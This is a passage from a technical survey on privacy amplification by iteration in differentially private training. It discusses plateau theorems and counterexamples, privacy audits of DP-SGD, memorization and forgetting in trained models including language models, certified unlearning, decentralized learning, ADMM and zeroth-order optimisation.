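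Their numerical example uses D = 0.5 and eight records. If eight devices hold one record each and the signal strength stays constant, the formula's privacy bound levels off after 144 rounds. With 10,000 devices and the other settings unchanged, this would take about 190 million rounds. The guarantee protects only against an outsider who sees the final model, not against the devices.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

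Annamalai's gradient function is discontinuous. With q = 0.1 and σ = 1, take two models at 374.99 and 375.01. The first rounds to 370, which leaves v = 4.99, strong evidence for the extra record. The second rounds to 380, which leaves v = −4.99, evidence against it. Before the next noisy gradient, the step moves the models to 2,660 and 280, so a gap of 0.02 becomes 2,380. The same jump occurs for models arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of 375, so no finite smoothness constant allows it. The jump also violates Hölder continuity, as Chien and Li note. The counterexample also never projects the model onto a bounded set.

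For each theorem with a plateau, the table lists the assumption that the counterexample violates. The last column applies the theorems to the running example, with n = 10,000, C = 1, D = 10, η = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and with β = ν = 1. Batches contain 100 records, except in the third row, which uses full batches.

| Theorem | Assumptions besides clipping and a bounded set | Violated by the counterexample | Plateau in the example |
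|---|---|---|---|
| Last draw of noise | None | Bounded set | 5,200α |
| Asoodeh and Diaz | Random batches | Bounded set | ε of about 5,500 |
| Chien and Li | Smooth loss or Hölder continuous gradient | Bounded set; continuous gradient | At least 1,050α |
| Kong and Ribero | Smooth, weakly convex loss; cyclic batches; small steps | Bounded set; smoothness | 6,250α |
| Liang and colleagues | Smooth loss; random batches | Bounded set; smoothness | 6,050α |

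The wireless analysis has the same two assumptions as the last row, smoothness and a bounded set, so the counterexample violates both.

The counterexample would satisfy these assumptions if we replaced each jump with a steep ramp and projected the model onto an interval wide enough to hold the total. The noise would rarely land on a narrow ramp, so the last model would still contain nearly all the evidence. The theorems would then apply, but β and D would be so large that the bounds would allow the leak. Smoothness and a bounded set therefore protect a record only if their constants are small enough.

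### Are the bounds low enough to be useful?

In the running example they are not. For a convex loss, the plateau is 0.08α with random batches and 0.04α with full batches. The lowest value in the table, 1,050α, corresponds to an ε of about 1,270, which gives no meaningful protection. Composition with full batches would need more than 50 billion steps to reach that table value. Sampling and composition, which do not require convexity, give an ε of 0.19 after 100 passes with batches of 100.

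More noise lowers the plateau, but a useful guarantee needs too much of it. For a Rényi bound of 0.1α, or an ε of about 2.2, lowering even the floor in Chien and Li's bound to the target requires noise at each step with a standard deviation of about D when ηβ = 0.1, and about a third of D when ηβ = 0.01. This noise is added to every parameter, and the published model contains the last draw in full. In the convex case, noise of only 1% of D per step gives a plateau of 0.04α.

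In a more realistic case, Liang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on 10,000 images with η = 0.1 and σ = 0.002, and kept the parameters in a set of diameter D = 20, 60 or 100. They estimated ε by attacking the trained models. The estimates levelled off over the epochs and were lower for smaller diameters, and they present this as agreeing with their theorem. But even for D = 20, and ignoring any stretching, the bound plateaus at 5 billion α, which is too high to explain why the measured values levelled off.

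ResNet-18 doesn't satisfy the smoothness assumption either. It uses rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the gradient can jump when a small change in the parameters moves a unit's input across zero.

The theorems also assume worst-case stretching at every step, although a step may shrink gaps in much of the set. For example, a step of size 0.1 near the bottom of either valley in the double well reduces a gap by a fifth. Chien and Li suggest analysing a network layer by layer and letting the continuity condition depend on the distance between the two models, which might give smaller constants.

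## What do attacks on trained models show?

For neural networks, the composition bound gives an upper bound on the privacy loss of DP-SGD, and the theorems about the final model rarely improve on it. Researchers find lower bounds by attacking models they have trained themselves. If an attack succeeds often enough, the true ε must be at least a certain size.

### From error rates to a bound on ε

A privacy audit carries out the test behind the definition of differential privacy many times over:

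1. The auditor picks an extra record, called a canary, and trains thousands of models with fresh noise, half of them with the canary and half without.
2. An attacker gives each published model a score, which should be higher if training used the canary.
3. The attacker sets a threshold, and the auditor counts the false positives and false negatives.
4. Because the number of runs is finite, the auditor replaces both error rates with upper confidence limits.
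5. The auditor computes the smallest ε that allows error rates this low.

If an attack has false-positive rate r and false-negative rate h, differential privacy requires 1 − h ≤ e^ε · r + δ, so ε is at least ln((1 − h − δ)/r). Suppose the attacker makes 10% false positives and 30% false negatives in 5,000 training runs, half with the target record and half without it. The 95% upper confidence limits on these rates are about 11.3% and 31.8%, so ε is at least about 1.8. Even an attacker who made no mistakes could show only that ε is at least about 6.5, because 2,500 correct guesses in each half cannot rule out an error rate of 0.15%.

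Many recent audits therefore assume that the tradeoff curve is Gaussian. The error rates then give

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − r) − Φ⁻¹(h).

In the example, μ is at least 1.69, which converts to an ε of at least 8.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This ε is higher than the previous one, though the evidence is the same, because it relies on an assumed shape for the curve. 5,000 runs are too few to measure a false-positive rate near 10⁻⁵.

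If the measured ε matches the theoretical one, nobody can improve the theorem for that setting. If it is lower, Annamalai points out, either a stronger attack could raise the measured ε or a better proof could lower the theoretical one. This made early audits of final models hard to interpret. The attacker typically added an image with a false label, called a canary, to the training data and checked whether the final model had a low loss on it. The measured ε stayed far below the composition bound, but nobody knew whether a better canary would have raised it to the bound.

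### Gradients chosen before training

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, gave the attacker more power by replacing the canary record with gradients that the attacker supplies directly. They could do this because DP-SGD's privacy guarantee covers any gradient within the clipping threshold C. The attacker knows the starting model, the data and the batches, but has to fix every gradient before training begins and then sees only the final model.

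The simplest attacker picks one parameter at random and every time inserts a gradient of the maximum permitted length C that acts only on that parameter. The score is how far the parameter has moved by the end of training. A mislabelled image is a weaker canary because its gradient may be shorter than C for part of the run, and the loss is only indirect evidence of its presence.

Cebere and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. One was a convolutional network with 62,006 parameters and the other was a ResNet-18 with 11 million. They used batches of 128 images, added noise with standard deviation 4C to the summed gradients, and used 5,000 models for every audit.

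In the first experiment, the attacker inserted the gradient at each of 250 steps. Composition gives μ = √250/4 = 3.95, or an ε of about 24 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the measured ε was practically the same. They match because the sum of the steps reveals as much as the individual steps when every step contains the same inserted gradient. The inserted gradients add up to 250C and the accumulated noise has standard deviation 4C√250, so their ratio is also 3.95.

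Ordinary gradients hardly affect this in a large network. A gradient of length C spread evenly over p parameters contributes C/√p to each, so even 128 gradients pointing the same way add only about 0.5C per parameter in the smaller classifier. In a third network, with 68 parameters and batches of 400 housing records, the same calculation gives 49C. Attacking a randomly chosen parameter no longer matched the bound there, but the attacker came close again by first simulating the training and choosing the parameter that moved least.

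So for these networks, hiding the intermediate models does not protect a record against an attacker who can make its gradient push the model in the same direction at every step. A real record may not be able to produce such gradients, but Cebere and colleagues cite work on specially built networks in which a real record nearly can.

The result changes when other steps separate the insertions. Cebere and colleagues also inserted the gradient at every fifth step of a run of 1,250 steps, and at every 25th step of a run of 6,250. Both runs still have 250 insertions, so the composition bound on ε is still 24. If the other gradients did not react to the inserted ones, the extra noise would lower ε to about 8.6 and 3.3, respectively. The measured values fell below the bound, and fell further with the wider spacing. Noise from steps that don't use the record therefore made it harder for this attacker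 to detect, which is the closest these experiments come to directly testing the 2018 idea on neural networks. The test covers only one attacker, whose inserted gradients are not designed to influence how the other records affect later steps.

Cebere and colleagues chose the threshold using the same scores from which they counted the errors, so the true confidence level is somewhat below the stated 95%. They also found little difference between the observed tradeoff curves and Gaussian ones, but they could compare them only at error rates that 5,000 runs can measure.

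### One early use and a steep ridge

To find out how much the other records could help an attacker, Cebere and colleagues let the attacker design the loss as well. The model is now a single number, and training uses the record only in the first step. That step leaves the model around C with the record and around 0 without it. The loss has a ridge halfway between, and every later batch pushes the model away from the ridge as hard as clipping allows. (The printed gradient has the opposite sign, which would make the loss convex and pull the model towards the ridge.)

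A batch of b records can change an update b times as much as one record can, so the measured ε depends on how b compares with the noise σ, in units of C. With b = 16, ε was about the same after 25 steps as after the first step, for every noise level up to σ = 8. When the batch was small compared with the noise, ε fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

Early in the run, noise can carry the model back over the ridge and erase the record's effect, but later the model is too far down one side to return. For b = 1 and σ = 8, a diffusion approximation suggests that the record's influence on the model's final side settles at about a quarter of its initial size. In a plain random walk, μ would drop to a fifth of its initial value after only 25 steps.

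The large-batch result is less convincing than it looks because the process, as printed, divides the noise by b in every step except the first. With b = 16, the 24 later draws add only 9% to the variance of the first, and even a flat loss would preserve 96% of μ. Annamalai's constructed loss, which stores the evidence from every step, supports the same conclusion without this problem, but it also needs large batches. The division changes nothing at b = 1, so the partial gain for small batches is unaffected. Given that gain, a theorem about non-convex losses with small batches is still possible, but not one in which the privacy loss of an early record always falls to zero.

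### Pretending that the loss is linear

*The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to estimate what an audit would find without training a thousand models. It computes the exact privacy loss of the final model assuming every loss function is linear, then uses the result as an estimate for neural networks.

With a linear loss, a record's gradient is the same at every model. Let the clipping threshold be 1, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to the summed gradients, and let each record enter a batch with probability p. After T steps, the final model is the starting point plus a sum of gradients and noise. An attacker who knows everything except whether training used the canary can subtract the known parts and measure what is left along the canary's gradient. The result is a draw from N(0, Tσ²), plus K if training used the canary, where K is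 the number of batches that contained it and has a binomial distribution with T trials and probability p.

For many steps and a small p, this pair is close to two Gaussians with μ = p√T/σ. Composition gives approximately p√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) in the same limit. The two agree when the noise is large. The composition value is 7% higher at σ = 2 and 3.7 times as high at σ = 0.5. With so little noise, someone who sees every step can often tell which ones used the canary, but the final sum doesn't show the steps separately.

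The two calculations therefore differ most for small batches, because a trainer who uses smaller batches can reach the same heuristic ε with less noise per step. Steinke and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with several batch sizes and adjusted the noise to keep the heuristic ε roughly constant. They did the same when fine-tuning Google's language model Gemma 2 on PersonaChat, a set of conversations.

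| Model and data | Batch size | ε from composition | Heuristic ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%, and the language model's quality barely changed. Steinke and colleagues conclude that the large batches favoured in current practice may improve the provable ε more than they improve privacy. The measured values fit this, since they hardly change while the composition bound for Gemma 2 more than triples. The measured values never exceeded the heuristic in these tests, but they were only a quarter to a third of it, which is too low to confirm that it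 is accurate.

The ε measured by attack came close to the heuristic in one artificial case, except in very short runs. Steinke and colleagues set the gradients of all other records to zero, inserted a constant gradient as the canary, and ran the process 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without it. Under these conditions the process is exactly the sum that the heuristic describes, so the agreement is a check on the calculation and the attack but is little evidence about neural networks.

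When the other records were real images, the same kind of gradient attack did much worse, and a mislabelled image worked better. This seems to conflict with the tight audit by Cebere and colleagues, who also used real images. One likely reason is that their attacker knew the batches. When each run draws its own batches, the other records' gradients differ between runs and act as extra noise.

The heuristic can also be too low. A penalty that resets the model to zero before each update leaves only the last step in the final model, and at some settings one step reveals more than the heuristic predicts for many steps. In one example with three steps, p = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a penalty that halves the model at each step gives a true ε of at least 2.274, compared with 2.222 for the linear loss and 2.182 for a single step. Over a wide range of settings, Steinke and colleagues found that ε under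 this penalty exceeded the heuristic by at most 3%, after taking the heuristic's highest value over all shorter runs.

Much larger failures require more contrived setups. In one, the penalty moves each parameter's value to the next parameter and multiplies it by a large constant, so the final model records what happened at every step. In another, there is no penalty, and the other records' gradients copy and amplify the evidence. The measured ε then matches the composition bound. Steinke and colleagues do not expect real data to behave like this, but they have no condition that rules it out, so a trainer cannot report the heuristic ε as a guarantee.

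### Do early examples become harder to detect?

The audits so far compare whole training methods, whereas the 2018 theorem predicts that a record becomes harder to detect as more steps follow its last use. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues looked for this effect in training without added noise. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included some extra examples. They then removed those examples, continued training, and attacked the models at intervals.

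Researchers inserted extra images ten times at epoch 50 while training a model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ten epochs (about 50,000 steps) later, when an attacker who allowed 10% false positives claimed that an image had been used in training, the claim was right about 65% of the time. The attacker therefore detected roughly 19% of the inserted images. By itself, that result would be compatible with an ε of about 0.6. For a speech recogniser, the attacker tried to pick out inserted sentences from a list of candidates. The sentences became about 330 times harder to guess in the first 10,000 steps after training stopped using them. In a small language model with 110 million parameters, inserted strings of random tokens were as hard to detect as unseen ones after at most 10,000 steps.

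Attack precision fell below 70% within 200 steps for images that appeared once in training, but took about 20,000 steps for images that appeared ten times. It also fell more slowly for unusual examples than for typical ones. Model size and most optimiser settings had little effect.

When the examples were inserted had no consistent effect on how fast their trace faded. In the language model, the curves were similar whether insertion came after 10% or 50% of training. This does not contradict the theorem, because its divisor is the number of steps since a record was used, not the record's position in the run.

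Jagielski and colleagues also tested training without added noise against an attacker who knew all the other data and the exact order of the batches. On a small image classifier, this attacker could repeat the training with and without the target example and compare the results. The attack was still 97% accurate 95 epochs after the example was used. The forgetting in the other experiments must therefore have depended on what the attacker did not know.

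They also proved that random data can take the place of noise in a simple problem, estimating the mean of a Gaussian with covariance Σ. One run starts with a step on an example v, the other with a step on −v, and both continue with k fresh random examples. The divergence between the results is at most

D_α ≤ (2α/k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v,

which falls like 1/k, as in the 2018 theorem. Each step also shrinks the gap by the factor c = 1 − 2η, and the exact divergence has (1 − c²)/(c^(−2k) − 1) in place of 1/k. That is the factor for strict contraction with Gaussian noise, and here the data supply the noise.

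Differential privacy cannot count this randomness, because it must protect a record even from someone who knows all the others. The experiments are consistent with the trend the theorem predicts, but they do not test its bound. The trend also has exceptions. In a clustering problem that Jagielski and colleagues constructed, a single outlier decides which two of three groups the algorithm merges. Adding more data never reverses the decision, and an attacker can detect the outlier with 97% accuracy.

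### What a language model retains

Larger language models show a similar pattern. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia and OLMo models, which have between 1 and 12 billion parameters and whose training order is documented. They ranked training texts by the probability the final model assigns them and compared this ranking with the training order. Texts used later tended to have higher probability. An independently trained model showed almost no such correlation.

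The trace of the training order remained after further training. Among more than 40 fine-tuned versions of these models, the correlation had a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six. However, the test combines many texts, and the probability of a single text is too noisy to reveal when the model was trained on it.

A learning rate that changes during training complicates this pattern. Jagielski and colleagues had already noticed this on ImageNet, where the learning rate fell to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 60. Traces of images inserted just before the drop faded much more slowly than traces of images inserted after it, because the later, smaller updates did less to overwrite them.

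Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, separated the two influences in a controlled experiment. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin toss. They then compared the result with the official run, which used the same data apart from the inserted documents. They needed the held-out document in each pair because scientific papers used in neither run also became more probable, and this increase was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself.

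In the finished model, early and late documents look almost equally detectable. The effect of a single use rises only slightly with its position. Without the intermediate models, one might conclude that the model forgets nothing, but they show otherwise. For documents that the model saw only once:

| When training used the document | Peak effect on log-probability per token | Share left at the end |
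|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 0.018 in both rows. Because the learning rate falls steadily to zero, early documents have a larger initial effect than late ones, but later training overwrites most of it, while most of the late documents' effect remains. The shares are upper limits because the first saved model after a document's use comes, on average, about 500 updates after that use.

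Such a cancellation would not follow from the theorem for noisy SGD. Suppose the step size falls linearly to zero and k steps remain, including the record's own. A late record then changes the model less, but the noise added after it is also smaller. The one-pass bound by Feldman, Koren and Talwar gives the record roughly 3/k of the privacy loss of a single step, compared with 1/k at a constant step size, so early records would still have a much stronger guarantee. The flat result for OLMo 2 comes from a learning-rate schedule in training without added noise, so it is not evidence against the theorem.

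Repetition again mattered. The average effect of a scientific paper grew in proportion to the number of times it was inserted, up to 32. At a 1% false positive rate, an attacker who could compare the model with the official run detected 6% of papers used once, 14% of those used twice, 41% of those used four times and 79% of those used eight times. The last two figures are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

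Further training does not always erase much. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the full official process that turns OLMo 2 into a chat assistant, without showing either model the inserted documents again. For documents used once, 89% of the average effect survived, but it was no longer concentrated in the same documents. The correlation between the documents' effects before and after this process was only 0.32.

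## Which other algorithms does the argument cover?

In several of those experiments, further training made records harder to detect, but without added noise nobody could guarantee by how much. The 2018 argument gives such a guarantee for noisy training with convex losses, and little of it is specific to gradient descent.

### The general recipe

The proof needs an algorithm that alternates contractions with noise and touches the record in only a few steps. Chan, Xie and Zhao (2023), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration for ADMM with (Strongly) Convex Objective Functions*, restate a theorem by Balle and colleagues that covers many such algorithms. Start two copies of the algorithm from different states z and z′, and let both process the same data. Suppose every step meets two conditions:

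- If both copies draw the same noise, the step never moves them further apart.
- The Rényi divergence between their outputs after one step is at most κα‖z − z′‖², for some constant κ.

After T steps, the divergence is then at most κα‖z − z′‖²/T. In noisy SGD, κ is 1/(2η²σ²), which gives the earlier bound for two starting points.

To apply this to a new algorithm:

1. Decide what the algorithm passes from one step to the next, and find a measure of distance under which no step moves two states apart.
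2. Bound the distance s that the record can open in the step that uses it.
3. Find κ, which says how well the noise in one step hides a small displacement.
4. Spread s evenly over the T later steps, which gives a total of καs²/T.

Line 1 can use a distance other than the usual one. Chan and his coauthors point out that the proof only requires half a displacement to have half the length. *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2023) extends the argument to Pufferfish privacy, a generalisation of differential privacy that can handle correlated records.

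### Removing someone's data after training

Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company erase their data. Deleting a record from the dataset doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Retraining without the record removes that influence but takes a whole training run. The goal of certified unlearning is to update the model with less computation than retraining, and to bound the divergence between the updated model and one trained without the record.

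Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, train with noisy SGD on batches in a fixed cycle. To remove a record on request, they replace it with another and continue the same noisy updates. From then on, the run applies the same maps as a run that never used the old record, but from a different starting point. The extra steps reduce the old record's trace in the model, as steps on public data did at the end of a single pass.

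Altschuler and Talwar allowed for a starting distance of D, the width of the whole set. Chien and colleagues find a much smaller one by giving both training runs the same noise, as in the earlier argument for strongly convex losses. In a fixed cycle, the record adds at most 2ηL/b to the gap once per pass of N = n/b steps, so for such losses the gap never exceeds

Z = 2ηL/(b(1 − c^N)).

After K further passes without the record,

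D_α ≤ (αZ²/(2η²σ²)) · c^(2KN).

The printed bound is twice as high, but the lemma behind it gives this value. The formula counts only the last draw of noise. The exact factor for strict contraction, (1 − c²)/(c^(−2KN) − 1), is smaller and can replace c^(2KN).

In the running example with m = 0.1, Z is about 0.003, compared with D = 10. Suppose the trainer adds only a hundredth of the usual noise, so σ = 0.01. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the last use of a record in the final batch then adds an ε of about 12 by itself, which is poor protection. One further pass without the record lowers the ε for unlearning to about 0.86, and two passes lower it to 0.29. Unlearning can work with much less noise than private training needs, but it protects only the people who ask for removal and leaves everyone else with the weak guarantee.

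Retraining removes a record completely after any number of steps, but the new model is of little use until it gets close to where training settles. If it starts a distance D from there, unlearning takes about ln(D/Z)/ln(1/c) fewer steps than retraining, whatever the target ε. In the example, the difference is about 800 steps, or eight passes.

Chien and his coauthors tested the method on two-class logistic regression, using handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. They removed 100 records one after another, each with an ε of 0.01. With batches of 32, each removal took at most one pass over the data, compared with 10 for training from scratch. With batches of 512, it took at most five passes, compared with 50. Unlearning therefore needed about a tenth of the computation. The abstract's figures of 2% and 10% compare the method with earlier unlearning methods, not with retraining.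 The experiments set δ to 1/n, which is larger than experts usually advise.

A series of requests is easy to handle because, by the triangle inequality, each new request adds at most Z to the gap left by the previous ones.

*Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, uses the diffusion argument with full batches. It starts from the privacy guarantee of training itself, which for strongly convex losses is the plateau that Chourasia and colleagues found. Each extra step multiplies this guarantee by a factor that is at best about e^(−2ηm/α), so the decay is slow at the high orders α that a small ε requires. For a single removal in one full-batch step, this method gives a better guarantee than the distance argument, because the distance argument has to hide all of Z with one draw of noise. The method works poorly for many requests because Rényi divergence has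 only a weak form of the triangle inequality, and each request doubles the order at which the previous guarantee must hold.

In tests on logistic regression, one unlearning step was enough to remove one record and leave a model about as accurate as a retrained one, which took 10,000 steps. Removing 100 records at once took up to about 2,500 steps. These comparisons somewhat overstate unlearning's advantage, because retraining began from random parameters centred on 1,000, far from the solution.

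The diffusion argument also gives a bound for non-convex losses, but the time it requires grows exponentially with (D + 2ηL)²/(η²σ²). In the running example, that exponent is about 10,400. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight enough to use.

Losses that are convex but not strongly convex are also difficult. The gap can then grow to 2ηLE/b over E training passes, and the distance argument gives

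D_α ≤ 2αL²E²/(b²σ²KN).

With E = 100, K = 1 and σ = 1, this is 0.02α, no better than the composition bound for the original training. The formula does not account for the noise added during training. If we apply the 2018 theorem to all E + K passes, and the record is in the first batch of the cycle, E + K replaces K in the denominator and the bound falls to 0.0002α. But nearly all of that protection existed before the request, and halving the bound would take another 100 passes. For such losses, the theory gives little reason to expect quick unlearning after long training.

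### Passing the model from person to person

When a model travels between devices, the next device receives it after only one more draw of noise, but later devices receive it after many. *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* (Cyffers and Bellet, 2020) defines a guarantee that reflects this difference, called network differential privacy. For every pair of users u and v, the messages that v sends and receives must have nearly the same distribution even if all of u's data changes, not just one record.

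If the model goes round a fixed ring, the user just after u always receives it with a single draw of noise, so the worst pair gains nothing from iteration. Cyffers and Bellet therefore send the model to a random user at every step. The probability that v first receives it after exactly k draws of noise, counting u's own, is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(k−1). The one-pass bound for k draws is 2αL²/(kσ²), and averaging it over k gives

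(2αL²/σ²) · ln n/(n − 1).

Later visits to v add no privacy loss for u unless u has contributed again in the meantime, because the steps in between only process a model that v has already seen. Cyffers and Bellet report that ε improves by a factor of order ln n/√n in some regimes.

As with random stopping, this bound requires a limit on α, and the gain in ε can be much smaller than the bound suggests. In the earlier example with σ = 10, averaging the values of δ instead gives an ε of about 0.46 for one contribution by u with respect to v, the same as for shuffling.

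Collusion weakens the guarantee further because colluding users act as one observer, whom the model reaches more often than it reaches any one of them. On a ring, two colluding users on either side of u can compare the model before and after u's update, so only u's own noise protects u.

Most real networks don't link every pair of users directly. In *Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks*, Cyffers, Bellet and Upadhyay (2024) let users pass the model to randomly chosen neighbours in any connected network, and calculate a separate privacy loss for each pair of users. They assume that users know whom they send the model to but not who sent it to them, which anonymous routing can ensure. They find better privacy guarantees between nearby users than gossip algorithms provide, where all users repeatedly average their models with those of their neighbours.

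*Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) replaces the Rényi divergences with tradeoff functions, which can be averaged over the random route without the limit on α. It also weights each possible delay by the probability that v first sees the model after that delay. The earlier analysis used the probability that the model is at v then, even if v had already seen it. The first-visit probabilities are easy to compute recursively, because the model either goes directly from u to v or goes to another user and must reach v from there in one step fewer.

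Suppose each user makes h noisy updates before passing the model on, and v is the t-th user to hold it after u, so u's immediate successor has t = 1. For convex losses, shifted interpolation gives μ = (Δ/σ)√(h/t) for v's first sighting of the model. The paper's printed formula for convex losses gives a lower value than the exact one for linear losses, but its formula for strongly convex losses approaches the formula above as c approaches 1. For non-convex losses, the paper uses plain composition, so the μ for a sighting doesn't fall as t increases.

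The last step composes the privacy loss from one sighting over all of v's visits. The number of visits is random and can exceed the bound used in the theorem. If that bound is twice the average number of visits, the theorem requires about 5.8n² steps to keep the probability of exceeding it below 10⁻⁵, or about 380,000 steps for 256 users. With fewer steps, either the bound or the failure probability has to be larger.

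In experiments with a small neural network on MNIST, the tighter accounting required less noise. At ε = 5 on a sparse but well-connected communication network, test accuracy was 65% with the earlier Rényi accounting, 71% with Rényi accounting and first-visit probabilities, and 79% with tradeoff functions. On a complete communication network, the accuracies were 81%, 85% and 87%. Because the loss of a neural network is non-convex, the theory supports these guarantees only if the accounting leaves out amplification by iteration.

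### Splitting a problem into alternating parts

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) minimises a sum f(x) + g(y) under a linear constraint Ax + By = c₀. Typically f is the loss on people's data and g is a penalty on the model. The method improves x with y held fixed, then y with x held fixed, and updates a third variable λ based on how far x and y still violate the constraint. Two groups applied the argument to ADMM in different ways.

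*From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (Cyffers, Bellet and Basu, 2023) rewrites the iteration in terms of a single vector u. The building block is the proximal step, which sends u to the point v that minimises p(v) + ‖v − u‖²/(2γ) for a convex function p. This step moves towards lower values of p while staying close to u. Going twice as far in the same direction gives the reflection of u, and the map from u to its reflection is a contraction. For example, if p(v) = av²/(2γ) in one dimension, with a ≥ 0, the proximal step multiplies u by 1/(1 + a) and the reflection multiplies it by (1 − a)/(1 + a), which lies between −1 and 1.

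One ADMM iteration reflects u once for each part of the objective, then averages the result with u. Each reflection is a contraction, and chaining contractions or averaging one with the identity gives another contraction, so the iteration is a contraction in the usual distance. The loss can have corners, which the argument does not allow for ordinary gradient steps. But each update requires solving a small optimisation problem that involves a user's whole loss function.

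Cyffers and her coauthors apply this to a model that passes between random users. If the loss is L-Lipschitz and σ is the noise scale in their update, the privacy loss from one contribution is 8αγ²L²/σ² against an observer who sees every message. Against another user, it is 8αγ²L² ln n/(nσ²), again with a condition that limits α. They describe the improvement as ln n/n², but the two formulas differ by a factor of ln n/n. On a small regression problem, they found that private ADMM tended to do better than DP-SGD when the privacy requirement was strict.

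Chan and colleagues study a version that takes less computation because it needs only one gradient of a user's loss per iteration. It has to pass on both x and λ, which violates both conditions that the argument requires.

An iteration can move two states apart. Take A to be the identity, leave out y and g, and let the step size be close to zero. Two states with the same λ but different x then keep almost the same distance in x, while the update of λ copies that distance into λ as well. The squared distance between the states roughly doubles. To repair this, Chan and his coauthors measure distance with

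‖(x, λ)‖*² = ‖x‖² + (η/ρ) · ‖λ − ρAx‖²,

where ρ is the weight that the method puts on violations of the constraint. For convex losses with smoothness at most 1/η, no iteration increases this distance. In the example, the step size η gives changes in λ very little weight, and a slight shrinking of x makes up for them.

Another problem is that the algorithm adds noise only to x. The current state determines the next λ exactly, so two different states can produce values of λ that an observer can tell apart with certainty, which would make κ infinite. Chan and his coauthors therefore treat two iterations as one step. The noise added to x in the first iteration reaches λ in the second, which then adds fresh noise to x.

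This works only if A has no more rows than columns, and rewriting the constraints ensures this. Otherwise λ could have more coordinates than the noise can cover, and λ might retain enough copies of an early x to reveal that x.

For a record used in the first of 2T + 1 iterations, the result is

D_α ≤ (C_A/T) · αΔ²/(2σ²), with C_A = max(2, 3/(ρη)) · (1 + ρη‖A‖²).

Here ησ is the standard deviation of the noise added to x, as in noisy SGD. The constant C_A is at least 5 once the constraints are in the required form. The bound therefore gives no gain in the first 11 iterations, and after that it is at least about ten times the noisy SGD bound for the same number of iterations. It still falls like 1/T, and for strongly convex losses it also falls exponentially.

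### Training from loss values alone

DP-SGD has to clip every record's gradient separately, which takes a lot of memory in large models. Zeroth-order methods avoid gradients. They nudge the parameters a small distance ξ forwards and backwards along a random direction u, and estimate the slope from the two losses as

(f(w + ξu) − f(w − ξu))/(2ξ).

The trainer clips this number for each record, averages the results, adds noise and moves the model along u. Chien, Chen and Li (2026) note in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* that others have privately fine-tuned models with over 60 billion parameters this way, using composition to track the privacy loss.

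Under composition, the noise should go only along u, because replacing a record changes only how far the model moves in that direction. Noise in other directions reduces accuracy without hiding anything. But if the observer sees only the final model, later noise has to hide gaps from earlier steps, which can point in any direction. Chien and colleagues therefore add part of the noise along the current directions to hide the record's latest effect, and the rest to every parameter to hide what remains of earlier effects.

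Steps restricted to randomly drawn directions are not always contractions, even for convex losses. Take the loss w₁²/2 for a model with two parameters, and two models that differ by (1, −1). A full gradient step of size 1 shortens the difference to (0, −1), but the same step restricted to the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 lengthens it to (0.5, −1.5). Any one draw of directions moves some pairs of models apart in this way, but a step that uses many directions is unlikely to move a fixed pair much farther apart.

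The contraction lemma needs a limit that holds for all pairs of models at once, so it cannot use this fact. Chien and his coauthors instead build a third run, as in shifted interpolation, and steer it from one training run to the other. They need the limit only for the pairs that the runs visit. If a step widens the gap more than expected, the third run may miss its target, and they add the probability of this to δ.

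Let q be the number of directions per step, C the clipping threshold for the slopes, and η²σ² the total variance of the noise, summed over all d parameters. For strongly convex, β-smooth losses and full batches, ε is then of order

√[(C² ln(1/δ)/(n²σ²)) · min(T, βDn√d/(qC))].

As printed, the corollary has the minimum outside the root, which doesn't fit the theorem it is derived from. As in first-order training, the privacy loss stops growing after enough steps. For non-convex losses, the theorem gives a bound that whoever trains the model must compute numerically.

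Chien and his coauthors recommend using more directions per step (a larger q) because this lowers the plateau, whereas q makes no difference under composition with noise along the directions. They also recommend directions at right angles to one another, because independent random directions partly overlap, which weakens the limit on stretching.

Using more directions lowers the Rényi plateau but also adds noise to the model, because the formula for the plateau assumes a step size of q/β, and larger steps add more noise. For a bowl-shaped loss, the excess loss from this noise in a long run grows roughly in proportion to q, while the plateau falls in proportion to 1/q. Raising σ² would have the same two effects.

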